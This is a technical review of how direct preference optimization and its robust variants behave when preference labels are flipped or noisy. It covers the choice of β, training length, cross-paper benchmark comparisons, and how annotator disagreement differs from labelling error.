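In Luo and colleagues' simulations, random flips mainly shrank the coefficients, because flips do not bias the coefficients' direction when the features are Gaussian. DPO's relative error rose from 0.16 with no flips to 0.56 with 20% of pairs flipped and 0.87 with 40% flipped. Shrinking every coefficient by the factor for close pairs would be enough to produce errors of 0.4 and 0.8 at those two flip rates.

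Lowering β cannot correct label errors that mostly go in one direction. Qu and colleagues analyse a model with a separate flip rate for each direction. Suppose 30% of the labels that favour a short answer flip, but only 10% of those that favour a long one. If 60% of annotators truly prefer the short answer, only 46% of the recorded labels will favour it. DPO would then learn to favour the long answer, and changing β would affect only how strongly it did so.

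### When each pair has one label

A large model may be able to memorise the single label on a pair. To see what margin that label justifies, suppose that before it is seen, every share of annotators preferring A, from 0% to 100%, is equally likely. If the label favours A, the expected share is then 2/3 − ε/3, which is 67% with no flips, 60% at ε = 0.2 and 53% at ε = 0.4. At β = 0.1, the corresponding margins are 6.9, 4.1 and 1.3.

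When each pair has a single label, the justified margin falls as flips increase, but DPO's loss keeps falling as the margin grows, whatever the flip rate. The developer therefore has to limit the margin, and a larger β is one possible way to do so. With plentiful labels the problem is reversed, because more flips shrink DPO's margin while the justified margin stays the same. Real training lies somewhere between the two cases, because similar pairs act partly as repeated labels.

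### Learning rate and stopping time

A larger β restrains a memorised label only if training runs for long enough. Suppose plain gradient descent could move one pair's margin freely, starting from h = 0. Let s be the learning rate times the number of steps times the squared length of the bracketed vector in DPO's gradient. The scaled margin z = βh then satisfies

z + e^z = 1 + β²s

The table gives the resulting margin h after a short run and a long one:

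| β | h at s = 100 | h at s = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.4 | 63 |
| 0.1 | 4.4 | 46 |
| 0.2 | 6.5 | 30 |
| 0.5 | 6.3 | 16 |
| 1 | 4.6 | 9 |

After enough training, a larger β always keeps the model closer to the reference policy, which fits the usual account of β as a restraint. Early in training, however, raising β from 0.05 to 0.2 moves the model further from the reference policy, because β also multiplies the size of each step. This fits He and colleagues' account of a larger β as a stronger update. The early effect should be weaker with AdamW.

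β and the learning rate enter this equation only through the product β²s, and the same product appears in a theorem from *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* The theorem covers training for up to t steps, where for DPO

t ≤ sin(δ) / (learning rate × β²)

and δ is a small angle that limits how far the model's decision boundary may turn. Doubling β cuts the permitted number of steps to a quarter, and halving the learning rate doubles it. Within this window, a model can rank almost all new pairs correctly even when the flip rate is close to one half, provided that it has enough data and that the prompts form two well-separated clusters. Early in training, the pattern that most labels share outweighs the individual false ones.

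The window is a condition for the proof, so training for longer won't necessarily fail. The theorem covers only whether the model ranks a pair correctly, not how large the margin is. It also assumes that answers are one token long and that the prompt's cluster determines which answer is better, a much simpler setting than ordinary dialogue.

Flipped labels slow learning from the start of training. At h = 0, correct and flipped labels have the same gradient weight, so the average push towards the better answer is 1 − 2ε times its clean value, or 40% of it when 30% of labels are flipped. A stopping time that suits clean data may therefore be too early for noisy data.

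Luo and colleagues' language-model runs illustrate the conflict. For ordinary DPO, with β = 0.01 and a learning rate of 0.00001, they measured the win rate against a model that had made two passes through clean labels, and the accuracy on clean test pairs:

| Flip rate | Win rate, one pass | Win rate, two passes | Accuracy, one pass | Accuracy, two passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 37.8% | 50.0% | 64.7% | 66.7% |
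| 10% | 33.6% | 45.9% | 65.5% | 65.5% |
| 20% | 30.1% | 41.7% | 65.7% | 64.8% |
| 30% | 26.4% | 34.5% | 65.9% | 65.3% |

The second pass improved the model's answers at every flip rate, though by less at 30%. Accuracy fell slightly at flip rates of 20% and 30%, so a developer who stopped training at peak accuracy would have chosen the worse model. With β as low as 0.01, a pair's margin must reach 100 before its scaled margin reaches 1, which means many pairs were probably still far from losing their influence.

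The training margin is no better as a guide to when to stop training. In one experiment, Hiss and colleagues paired correct solutions to arithmetic problems with incorrect ones. When they chose the solutions at random, the margin grew throughout training, but accuracy stopped improving about halfway.

### What rDPO's bound implies for β

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues' bound on rDPO's estimation error contains both β and ε, so it might seem to settle how one should change with the other. For log-linear policies, β enters through the factor 1/(γβ), where

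γ = 1/(2 + e^(4βα₀) + e^(−4βα₀))

is the smallest slope the sigmoid can have when every answer's score lies between −α₀ and α₀.

Because β and ε appear in separate factors, a higher flip rate multiplies the bound by the same factor at every β and does not change which β minimises it. Setting the derivative to zero gives β ≈ 0.39/α₀. If α₀ = 5, so that h cannot exceed 20, the bound is lowest at β = 0.077, whether 1% or 40% of labels flip. A much smaller β would put all the true preferences close to 50%, so the labels would carry little information, while a much larger β could make the preferences almost unanimous, which also makes the weights hard to estimate.

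A model with a low estimation error can still give poor answers, because the bound measures the distance from the optimal policy, and that policy changes with β. When β is very large, the optimal policy is almost identical to the reference policy, so a model could match it closely and gain nothing from training.

The best β also depends on the developer's goal. *Improved Bounds for Private and Robust Alignment* (2025) notes that research on training from a fixed dataset usually aims for the highest plain reward, while its own analysis of online training subtracts the KL penalty from the reward. If the penalty is part of the goal, β helps to define a good policy, and noise alone is no reason to change that definition. If the goal is plain reward, the model's shortfall from the best possible reward has two parts:

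reward lost because β restrains even the optimal policy + reward lost through estimation error

The loss from restraint grows with β, so the best β lies below the value that minimises estimation error. Flips increase the estimation error but not the loss from restraint. If the error behaves like its bound, more flips raise the best β towards 0.39/α₀, and more data lowers it. This applies to rDPO, whose loss already corrects the shrinkage that flips cause. Ordinary DPO lacks this correction, which is a further reason to use a lower β when data are plentiful.

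This reasoning shows which way to change β but not what value to use, since the actual error may be well below the bound. It also holds α₀ fixed while β varies. For a given reward, the optimal margins grow in proportion to 1/β, so a small enough β would push them outside the assumed limits.

### Sweeps of β on noisy pairs

Wu and colleagues tested flipped labels on IMDb film reviews. At β = 0.1, flipping 10% or 30% of the labels made both KL divergence from the reference policy and reward rise more slowly over one pass through the data. The theory predicts this because flips weaken the training signal at the start and reduce the final margin. One pass is not enough to separate these two effects.

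Lowering β did not undo the damage from 40% flips. By the earlier calculation, that would require dividing β by 5 to 12, depending on the pair. The result is more informative because Wu and colleagues compared reward at each level of KL divergence. If the flips had only shrunk every margin by the same factor, a lower β would have let the model move further from the reference model and reach the same reward as the model trained on clean data. The flips must also have changed which answers the model favoured, through uneven shrinkage, chance errors in a finite dataset, or both.

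Hiss and colleagues provide an independent sweep in the opposite direction. They took arithmetic problems that a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model solved in all eight attempts, had the same model judge which of its correct solutions was best and which was worst, and trained it on those pairs. They then tested it on harder problems. All the runs in the table used a learning rate of 0.000005 and four passes through the data:

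| β | Correct on a single attempt | Correct at least once in eight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.1% | 26% |
| 0.3 | 6.5% | 31% |
| 0.5 | 8.8% | 38% |
| 2 | 12.8% | 52% |
| 5 | 13.6% | 53% |

Before training, the model was correct on 10.6% of single attempts, so DPO at β = 0.1 halved its accuracy. Supervised fine-tuning on correct solutions reached 14.6%, higher than DPO at any β.

The labels were poor. The small model's rankings had an average correlation of only 0.15 with those of a much larger model. When labels carry so little information, it is sensible to stay close to a sound reference policy, as a high β does over a long run.

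But noise may not be the main reason a high β helped. The rejected solutions were also correct, so training against them could do harm even with perfect labels. Hiss and colleagues also ranked solutions by the model's uncertainty about each token, and those rankings agreed better with the larger model (correlation 0.44). DPO's best result with them was 13.9%, barely above the 13.6% with the noisier rankings. The sweep did not include clean labels, and it does not show whether fewer passes at β = 0.1 would have avoided the damage.

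A low β can worsen calibration even without added flips. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) reports training Mistral 7B on 3,000 UltraFeedback pairs with β at 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2. After one pass, the models trained with a lower β gave confident false answers more often, and their confidence was a poorer guide to whether they were right. At β = 0.05, the model gave confident false answers to 7.6% of about 22,000 questions. A developer who lowers β to offset the shrinkage from flips should therefore check calibration as well as win rates.

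## How the methods compare when labels are flipped on purpose

Researchers test how well methods resist false labels by flipping a known share of a dataset's labels at random, then training models on the result with several methods. Four teams have run such tests on overlapping sets of methods, and each team included its own.

| Team | Models | Data | Labels reversed | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
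| Ray Chowdhury and colleagues | GPT-2-large | IMDb | 40% | Sentiment classifier's score |
| Wu and colleagues | Pythia-2.8B | HH | 0% to 40% | Accuracy on test pairs; GPT-4's choice between the model's answer and the dataset's chosen one |
| Liang and colleagues | Mistral 7B, Llama-2 7B | UltraFeedback, Alpaca Comparison, TL;DR | 0%, 20%, 40% | GPT-4's choice between the model's answer and a fixed one |
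| Qu and colleagues | Llama-2 7B | TL;DR, HH | 20%, 30%, 40% | GPT-5.1's choice between the method's answer and DPO's |

### Film reviews with 40% of labels reversed

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues built preference pairs whose correct labels they knew. They gave GPT-2-large the first 20 tokens of a film review, sampled four continuations and paired them up. A sentiment classifier scored each continuation for positive sentiment, and the researchers kept only pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.1. They then reversed 40% of the labels and trained each method for 1,000 steps on 10,000 pairs.

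The table gives the average classifier score of the trained models' reviews. It also gives the margin h at which each loss would settle with unlimited labels at β = 0.1, assuming that cDPO and rDPO both used ε = 0.4. SLiC is an earlier method with a hinge loss, whose gradient for a pair is zero once the scaled margin reaches 1.

| Loss | Margin with unlimited flipped labels | Score, 400 steps | Score, 1,000 steps |
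|---|---|---|---|
| cDPO | 0.8 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| IPO | 1.0 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| DPO | 4.1 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| SLiC | 10 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| rDPO | none | 0.99 | 0.99 |

rDPO matched the 0.99 that DPO reached on clean labels. But the final scores fall in almost the same order as the margins, so the test may mostly measure how far each loss lets the model move. Moving further carries no penalty here, because the score depends only on sentiment and not on distance from the reference policy. A lower β might have brought DPO much closer to rDPO, but the researchers kept β at 0.1 for DPO, cDPO and rDPO alike.

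DPO's score also varied within its one run, from 0.93 after 200 steps to 0.72 after 400 and 0.88 from step 600 onwards. The drop between steps 200 and 400 is larger than the final gap between DPO and rDPO. The learning rate of 0.001 may partly explain it, since Liang and colleagues found that a rate a thousand times smaller worked best for their larger models. The paper's error margins, such as ±0.32 for DPO, describe the spread among generated reviews, not among repeated training runs. The spread would be about that size if the classifier scored about 12% of DPO's reviews near 0 and the rest near 1.

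Ray Chowdhury and colleagues also applied the three losses to a reward model and then trained a policy by reinforcement learning. The ordinary loss scored 0.78, the cDPO version 0.87 and the rDPO version 0.94. Label smoothing therefore helped the reward model, although it had hurt the policy when applied to it directly.

Their dialogue experiment used HH with its original labels, although it is often cited as further evidence of resistance to flips. With Llama-2 7B as the policy and GPT-4 as the judge, rDPO improved the starting model's win rate by 51.2%, DPO by 45.8% and cDPO by 39.2%. With GPT-2-large and a Llama-2 judge, the order was the same, with improvements of 24.3%, 22.2% and 18.3%. The researchers gave cDPO the ε that had worked best for rDPO rather than tuning it separately.

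### Dialogue, where two measures disagree

Wu and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B on HH for one pass, with β fixed at 0.1 and β′ at 1. Accuracy again means the share of test pairs ranked as labelled, so guessing would score 50%. All figures are percentages:

| Method | Accuracy, 0% flips | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | Win rate, 0% flips | Win rate, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 63.6 | 62.3 | 61.3 | 58.5 | 55.2 | 54.4 | 49.0 |
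| rDPO | 64.4 | 62.7 | 62.5 | 60.6 | 57.1 | 52.2 | 53.5 |
| Dr. DPO | 66.2 | 65.4 | 64.2 | 62.7 | 58.8 | 56.7 | 61.7 |

Dr. DPO had the highest accuracy at every flip rate. It led DPO by 2.6 points with no added flips and by 3.6 points at 40% flips, so most of its lead did not depend on the added flips. Between those two conditions, its accuracy fell by 7.4 points, about the same as rDPO's 7.3 and slightly less than DPO's 8.4.

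Wu and colleagues attribute the early lead to errors already present in HH. That is possible, but Dr. DPO also sharpens preferences that are correct, and this could improve results on clean data too. On TL;DR, with no labels reversed, Dr. DPO's win rate was 71.3% and DPO's was 46.7% at a sampling temperature of 0.5. (Temperature controls how random the model's choice of words is.)

The win rates are harder to interpret. When the researchers reversed 40% of the training labels, Dr. DPO's win rate rose from 56.7% to 61.7%, even though its accuracy fell by more than seven points. In another evaluation, at a temperature of 0.7, Dr. DPO's win rate rose from 53.6% to 56.7% and IPO's rose from 51.2% to 52.4%. DPO's barely changed, from 48.3% to 48.5%, and only cDPO's fell, from 48.0% to 46.1%.

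False labels contain no information about which answers are better, so the rise must have another cause. It could be chance, because if each win rate came from 500 comparisons, random variation alone could produce a difference of about six points, before counting variation between training runs. Another possibility is that the training settings were too aggressive for clean labels, and the flips happened to restrain the model. The evidence for this explanation is weak, because raising β gave DPO only one more point on the original labels.

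The judge, GPT-4, may also value different things from the people who labelled HH. It compares the model's answer with the one an annotator preferred, so a model can win by being clearer or more detailed without agreeing with the annotators. The win rate therefore measures answer quality in GPT-4's opinion, and is a poor measure of how well a method recovers the original preferences from corrupted labels. Accuracy is a better measure of that, but it ignores the size of the margin, and a model can rank two existing answers correctly without writing good ones.

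GPT-4 compared each method's answers with DPO's on MT-Bench, a set of test questions for chat assistants. Dr. DPO did better than DPO both with the original labels and with 40% of them reversed. IPO did slightly better than DPO with the original labels but worse with the reversed ones.

### Larger models and three datasets

The widest comparison comes from Liang and colleagues, who tested two 7-billion-parameter models on three datasets. For dialogue, GPT-4 compared each answer with one from text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, on 805 prompts. For TL;DR, it compared 500 summaries with the dataset's chosen ones. The table shows how each win rate, in per cent, changed between no added flips and 40%:

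| Method | Mistral, UltraFeedback | Mistral, Alpaca | Mistral, TL;DR | Llama-2, UltraFeedback | Llama-2, Alpaca | Llama-2, TL;DR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 90.6 → 82.7 | 69.8 → 65.8 | 63.0 → 49.6 | 60.5 → 54.0 | 51.1 → 44.7 | 56.8 → 35.2 |
| IPO | 88.5 → 82.9 | 68.7 → 61.7 | 62.0 → 45.2 | 59.8 → 50.1 | 51.8 → 49.6 | 54.2 → 51.6 |
| rDPO | 87.0 → 83.2 | 68.5 → 66.3 | 62.4 → 52.6 | 57.8 → 55.9 | 49.8 → 49.9 | 54.8 → 46.0 |
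| cDPO | 76.3 → 58.9 | 65.1 → 62.1 | 59.4 → 49.4 | 54.0 → 54.2 | 52.2 → 48.2 | 52.2 → 43.0 |
| ROPO | 91.1 → 87.7 | 75.4 → 74.0 | 79.0 → 75.8 | 68.9 → 66.7 | 55.9 → 54.5 | 78.8 → 79.2 |

ROPO ranked first in every column, and its scores fell little as more labels were flipped. Its lead was largest on TL;DR, where it beat DPO by 16 points with Mistral and 22 with Llama-2 before any labels were deliberately flipped. As with Dr. DPO, much of the gain appeared on the original data.

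Part of ROPO's lead on TL;DR comes from longer training. At 20% flips, the main comparison uses DPO's score after one pass through the data and ROPO's after three, and ROPO leads by 21 points with Mistral and 36 with Llama-2. After one pass each, ROPO leads by 12 and 16 points. The extra passes lowered DPO's win rate, from 56.8% to 48.6% with Mistral, so stopping early was the right choice for DPO. ROPO can train for longer on noisy labels, which is an advantage, but the longer training takes more computation.

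When Mistral was trained on UltraFeedback with 40% of the labels flipped, ROPO's modified loss scored 3.1 points higher than rDPO and 3.5 points higher than IPO, even without ROPO's filtering and new answers.

The table's 90.6% for DPO is the published score of Zephyr, a model that another team trained, so the drop to 82.7% reflects differences in training as well as the flipped labels. The paper's appendix also prints the cDPO loss with its two weights swapped, which would train the model to favour the rejected answers. This is probably a misprint, since cDPO scored almost the same as DPO on TL;DR with Mistral at both 20% and 40% flips, but the discrepancy makes cDPO's unusually low scores on UltraFeedback less reliable.

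Some of the smaller gaps could be due to chance. With 805 prompts and win rates near 83%, two equally good models can score three or four points apart. The results on Mistral and UltraFeedback therefore don't show which of DPO, IPO and rDPO is best when 40% of labels are flipped.

### Direct comparisons with DPO

Qu and colleagues had GPT-5.1 compare each method's answers with DPO's on 800 prompts. They trained for one pass with LoRA, a technique that adjusts a small set of added weights and leaves the original model fixed. These are the percentages of comparisons that each method won:

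| Method | TL;DR, 20% flips | TL;DR, 30% | TL;DR, 40% | HH, 20% flips | HH, 30% | HH, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cDPO | 14.1 | 11.1 | 11.0 | 18.6 | 14.4 | 13.1 |
| IPO | 10.0 | 12.5 | 11.3 | 18.1 | 15.1 | 11.5 |
| rDPO | 45.4 | 53.6 | 52.4 | 44.5 | 49.9 | 41.4 |
| Dr. DPO | 55.4 | 60.9 | 49.6 | 60.5 | 60.6 | 39.9 |
| Meta-reweighted DPO | 61.6 | 61.1 | 61.1 | 65.1 | 74.0 | 40.6 |

The judge could declare a tie, so a method could score below 50% and still beat DPO. With 40% of labels flipped on HH, for example, rDPO won 41% of comparisons and lost 19%. In all six conditions, rDPO, Dr. DPO and the meta-reweighted method won more comparisons against DPO than they lost, while cDPO and IPO lost more than they won.

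Scores at different flip rates are not comparable, because the baseline at each rate was a DPO model trained on the same corrupted labels as the method being tested. A steady 61% on TL;DR could therefore mean that the meta-reweighted model and DPO got worse together. Comparing every model with one DPO model trained on clean labels would have avoided this problem.

cDPO appears to improve for a similar reason. On TL;DR it lost 36% of comparisons at 20% flips and 26% at 40%, but it also won fewer. Ties rose from 50% to 63%. With more labels reversed, DPO and cDPO probably both stayed closer to the reference policy and so wrote answers of similar quality.

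The methods rank in a similar order to the one for film reviews. cDPO and IPO, which set small target margins, did worst, while rDPO and Dr. DPO, which can push margins much further, did well. Without each model's KL divergence from the reference policy, it is unclear how much of the difference comes from handling false labels and how much from moving further in one pass.

At 40% flips on HH, the three leading methods each won between 39.9% and 41.4% of comparisons, which is too close to rank them. The meta-reweighted method's clearest advantages are on TL;DR at 40% flips and on HH at 30%.

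### What holds up in other teams' tests

Each team's method came first, or close to first, in that team's own experiments. Results from other teams are more informative because those teams had no reason to favour the method.

**rDPO** has the most consistent record at high flip rates. In Liang and colleagues' experiments, it beat DPO in all six columns at 40% flips, by 0.5 to 10.8 points. At 20%, it beat DPO only in the three Llama-2 columns. With the original labels, it did worse than DPO in all six, by 0.6 to 3.6 points. In Wu and colleagues' Pythia experiments, rDPO's win rate was also lower than DPO's with the original labels and higher at 40% flips.

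This pattern fits the fact that rDPO's correction adds variance, which is worth accepting only if enough labels are wrong. Liang and colleagues did not include ε = 0 in their search, so rDPO corrected for some flips even when the researchers had added none. Jian and Yang also found rDPO best under random flips, and Cao and colleagues found no improvement from it on data without such flips.

**Dr. DPO** also beat DPO when Qu and colleagues tested it. It won more comparisons than rDPO on both tasks with 20% and 30% of labels flipped, but slightly fewer at 40%, whereas its developers found it well ahead of rDPO at 40%. The benefit was much smaller in Kim and colleagues' reward-model scores. Its advantage over DPO therefore seems real in some settings but depends heavily on the model and data.

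ROPO has had less outside testing in these comparisons. Qu and colleagues describe it among earlier methods but leave it out of their baselines.

**cDPO** often performs worse than DPO, as it did on film reviews, in every comparison with Mistral, in every condition that Qu and colleagues tested, and in win rates on HH. On Llama-2 13B, for which Wu and colleagues give no flip rate, the win rates were 53.5% for cDPO, 59.1% for DPO, 60.5% for rDPO and 63.7% for Dr. DPO. But cDPO and DPO had almost the same accuracy on HH, at 55.3% and 55.2% with 40% of labels flipped. Smoothing had little effect on which answer the model ranked higher, which suggests that the lower win rates come from smaller margins.

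The main exceptions come from Liang and colleagues' tests with Llama-2 7B, where cDPO beat DPO in five of six conditions with added flips. On TL;DR with 40% of labels flipped, cDPO won 43.0% of comparisons and DPO won 35.2%. A limit on the margin can help when a model is overfitting false labels, even if the same limit is too strict in a short or cautious training run.

### Why the results for IPO conflict

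Results for IPO are less consistent across tests than those for any other method. IPO had the lowest final score on film reviews. On HH at 30% flips, its accuracy was 61.5%, three points above DPO's. With the original labels, its win rate was lower in one evaluation, at 50.8% against DPO's 54.4%, but higher than DPO's in the evaluation at temperature 0.7. In Liang and colleagues' tests, it beat DPO in seven of the twelve conditions with added flips.

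The results conflict most sharply on whether IPO outperforms DPO for Llama-2 7B on TL;DR with 20% of labels flipped. Liang and colleagues measured a win rate of 50.8% for IPO and 42.4% for DPO. Qu and colleagues compared the two methods directly and found that IPO won 10% of comparisons and lost 51.5%. The judges and opponents differed, but those differences alone are unlikely to explain such a large reversal.

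IPO's target margin may explain this. At a coefficient of 0.1, the target is 5, which is enough to rank two answers correctly but may leave the model writing much like the reference policy. That would help accuracy more than win rates. It would also protect a model that is training too aggressively but hold back one that has barely moved from the reference policy. Qu and colleagues used LoRA and a single pass, so their models may have barely moved.

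Testing this explanation would require trying IPO with smaller coefficients. Wu and colleagues fixed the coefficient at 0.1, and Liang and colleagues chose between 0.1 and 0.5, which correspond to target margins of 5 and 1. Neither group tested a larger margin, such as 50, which would need a coefficient of 0.01. A poor result in these tests is therefore weak evidence against squared losses in general.

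### How fair the comparisons were

The teams tuned their baselines to very different degrees. With the original HH labels, raising β to 0.15 removed nearly half of Dr. DPO's lead over DPO in win rate. Dr. DPO was more accurate than DPO at every β that Wu and colleagues tried, so tuning does not explain all of its advantage. But they kept β at 0.1 in their main comparison of all the methods.

Liang and colleagues searched for a learning rate and β on data without added noise, then kept those settings when they flipped 20% and 40% of the labels. A developer without clean labels might have to do something similar. But keeping the settings fixed could put DPO at a disadvantage, because its best β and stopping time change as labels get noisier.

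A new value of ε was searched for with each dataset and flip rate, while ROPO's α and the share of pairs to drop stayed fixed in the main tests. ROPO's lead over rDPO is therefore unlikely to come from a badly chosen ε. A developer would find the same search harder, because it requires measuring which trained model is best.

Qu and colleagues chose their method's confidence threshold using the same kind of judged comparisons that they report as results, which may inflate the method's reported performance.

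None of the four main comparisons reports how much results vary across repeated training runs. Such variation could explain an inconsistent result in the meta-reweighting paper. At 20% flips on TL;DR, training the weighting network on correct labels gave a win rate of 52.8%, while training it on translated prompts without clean labels gave 61.6%. At 30% and 40% flips, correct labels did slightly better. An unrepresentative clean set could also explain this. Without repeated runs, a gap of two or three points is not a good reason to choose one method over another.

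### What training libraries offer

A developer can try several of these losses without writing new code. TRL, an open-source library from Hugging Face, offered DPO, IPO, SLiC's hinge loss, cDPO and rDPO in its 2025 releases. Its defaults were ordinary DPO with β = 0.1 and no label smoothing. Setting the smoothing value above zero turned DPO into cDPO. The loss named "robust" was rDPO, which used the same smoothing value as ε and was identical to ordinary DPO if that value was left at zero.

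OpenRLHF, the library that Qu and colleagues used, also had settings for label smoothing and IPO. Wu and colleagues published separate code for Dr. DPO.

Implementation details can matter as much as the choice of loss. TRL's version of IPO averaged the log-ratios over the tokens in an answer, whereas most papers sum them. With a coefficient of 0.1, averaging gives a pair of 40-token summaries a total target margin of 200 instead of 5. Two teams could therefore both report "IPO with β = 0.1" after training towards very different targets.

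## Whether random flips stand for the errors in real preference data

rDPO's correction, ROPO's proof of noise tolerance and most of the benchmarks assume that every label has the same chance of being wrong. Real errors rarely look like this. Annotators make more mistakes on some pairs than on others, and they often disagree without anyone making a mistake. The evidence so far suggests that random flips are a fair guide to how much damage noise does, but a poor guide to which remedy works.

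### How often annotators disagree

In *Robust Preference Optimization with Provable Noise Tolerance for LLMs*, the first version of the ROPO paper, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) estimated that 25% to 45% of preference labels are noisy. They compared preferences between pairs of TL;DR summaries from several sources: the dataset's own labels, human annotators on 200 pairs, and two language models, Llama-2-70B and Qwen-Max, on 1,000 pairs. Agreement between sources ranged from 57% to 76%, so disagreement ranged from 24% to 43%, roughly the paper's noise range.

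The subtraction assumes that one source in each comparison is always right. If both sources err independently at the same rate ε, they disagree with probability 2ε(1 − ε). Agreement of 76% then implies each is wrong 14% of the time, and agreement of 57% implies 31%. If the two sources tend to make the same mistakes, the true rates could be higher.

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, collected noise rates from earlier papers and arrived at a range of 20% to 40%. They list 19% to 37% for people on MT-Bench, 22% for AI judges on TL;DR, and 21% to 27% for reward models on TL;DR. They call a preference noisy if it differs from a ground truth, such as an expert's choice, so these rates also measure disagreement with another judgement. This distinction is easily lost in citation, as in *PORT*, which gives 20%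 to 40% as the share of annotations with labelling errors, citing the ROPO paper.

### Why disagreement is not the same as error

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied two datasets that have several annotators for each pair. In MultiPref, with 10,000 pairs and four annotators for each, 39% of pairs had annotators on both sides, not counting pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference. In HelpSteer2, with 12,000 pairs and three to five annotators for each, the figure was 24%. The researchers then read samples of the contested pairs and sorted the causes. A pair can have more than one cause, and these were among the most common:

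| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Mistakes or broken text in an answer | 14% | 24% |

Only the last row resembles mislabelling, since one annotator may miss a mistake that another catches. In a more typical case, a user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer had 356 words and the other had 53, and an annotator could prefer either without being wrong.

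Most datasets don't show where raters disagreed. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, note that the vast majority either use one rater per pair or publish only a combined label. The original release of HelpSteer2 left out pairs with high disagreement. When a pair has a single label, researchers can't tell from it whether the rater clicked carelessly or sincerely held a minority opinion.

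Even with several annotators, careless labelling is hard to distinguish from a difference in preference. Some of the MultiPref annotators whom RE-PO rated as unreliable may have been careless, but an annotator who preferred short answers in a group that preferred long ones could also get a low score.

### Robust losses on unaltered data

If real datasets contain many errors, a robust loss should beat DPO even without added flips. On Anthropic HH, it often does. Dr. DPO and rDPO both beat DPO in their developers' tests. In the first ROPO paper, the win rates against the fine-tuned starting model were 58.3% for DPO, 61.2% for cDPO and 61.9% for ROPO.

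But the same experiment gives reason to doubt that label errors explain the gap. When Liang and colleagues reversed 10% of the HH labels at random, DPO's win rate rose to 62.5%, and at 40% it was still 59.2%. If reversing 40% of the labels does no harm on this measure, discounting the errors already in HH should not help much. cDPO and rDPO also change DPO's margins in opposite directions, so they probably can't both be correcting for the same errors.

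Other explanations are at least as plausible, such as the sharpening of correct preferences. Tuning may also have helped ROPO, because Liang and colleagues tried four values of its extra coefficient on each dataset after fixing DPO's settings.

The case is stronger on TL;DR, where ROPO won 82.3% of comparisons on the original labels and DPO won 73.2%. Liang and colleagues attribute this lead to noise already in the dataset. Flipping 10% of the labels at random cut DPO's win rate to 58.6%, but with the same share flipped, the win rate of IPO with label smoothing rose from 52.9% to 71.9%. If tuning or chance can produce a 19-point gain where a loss was expected, ROPO's nine-point lead is weak evidence that the original labels are noisy.

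### Errors that depend on the pair

*When Human Preferences Flip* models annotation in two stages. First, the annotator forms a true preference that follows the Bradley–Terry model. Then something unrelated to that preference, such as distraction or tampering, reverses the label with a probability ε that depends on the pair.

Flipping-aware DPO (FA-DPO), by Xu and colleagues, minimises the exact noisy-label loss from the discussion of rDPO, with a separate ε for each pair. At the start of training, a pair's gradient weight is ½ − ε. A pair with ε = 0.1 has a weight of 0.4, and one with ε = 0.5 has no influence. At ε = 0.8 the weight is −0.3, so the pair trains the model towards the answer labelled as worse.

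FA-DPO estimates ε by logistic regression on features, such as answer length, that stay the same when the two answers are swapped. The estimate can therefore depend on how much the lengths differ, but not on whether the longer answer is better. If annotators overrate long answers, they will make most of their errors on pairs where the shorter answer is better, but FA-DPO would give the same ε to similar pairs where the longer answer is better.

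Xu and colleagues proved that if ε is right for every pair, their loss on flipped data has the same optimum as the ordinary loss on clean data. They also proved that gradient descent finds the right flip model quickly if the policy's preferences are already exactly right. Each result assumes what the other is supposed to provide. In practice, the method relies on models learning general patterns before they memorise errors, and it fits the flip model early in training, before it starts alternating between the flip model and the policy. This warm-up raised accuracy at 20% flips from 77–85% to 97–99% on HH Golden, a version of HH whose chosen answers are better.

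**The tests.** To simulate errors that depend on the pair, the researchers gave a logistic model the same kinds of features and had it assign each pair a flip probability. They reversed every pair above 0.8, after adjusting the model so that the desired share of pairs crossed that line. These are the accuracies of a one-billion-parameter Pythia model on clean test pairs, in per cent:

| Method | UltraFeedback, no added flips | UltraFeedback, 40% | HH Golden, no added flips | HH Golden, 40% |
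|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 68.2 | 51.9 | 98.9 | 58.6 |
| rDPO | 70.1 | 47.7 | 96.8 | 56.8 |
| ROPO | 70.8 | 54.1 | 98.8 | 62.0 |
| FA-DPO | 73.1 | 70.8 | 99.6 | 98.8 |

rDPO, which has the most consistent record under heavy random flips, did worse than DPO here. FA-DPO lost almost no accuracy, but the flips followed a rule that it could learn. Xu and colleagues made the task harder by limiting its flip model to length features. Even so, the flip probabilities it learned closely matched the true ones, and they had a correlation of 0.95 with the average length of the two answers. Real annotators' mistakes are unlikely to follow length so closely.

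The results on original labels are better evidence about natural errors. On UltraFeedback, FA-DPO was almost five points more accurate than DPO, but its answers were no better, with a win rate of 66.9% against the fine-tuned starting model, compared with 67.0% for DPO.

### Near-ties

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, let annotators record a tie and changed the loss to use it. One of their two versions relies on a model that Rao and Kupper proposed in 1967, in which a judge notices a difference only if it exceeds a threshold a:

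- The first answer wins with probability σ(z − a).
- The second answer wins with probability σ(−z − a).
- The remaining probability goes to a tie.

With a = log 3 (about 1.1), two equally good answers each win a quarter of the time and tie half the time. Training on a pair labelled as a tie moves z towards zero. The second version uses a similar model that Davidson published in 1970.

For their translation experiments, the researchers sampled 32 translations of each sentence from a 7-billion-parameter model and scored them with BLEURT, an automatic measure of quality. The best and worst translations formed a clear pair. The two with the closest scores formed a tied pair, with the higher-scoring one marked as better. Adding the tied pairs to ordinary DPO lowered translation quality at almost every KL divergence from the reference policy. With the tie-aware losses, the same pairs caused no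 such drop, and the models reached DPO's best quality at a smaller divergence. Results on TL;DR were similar.

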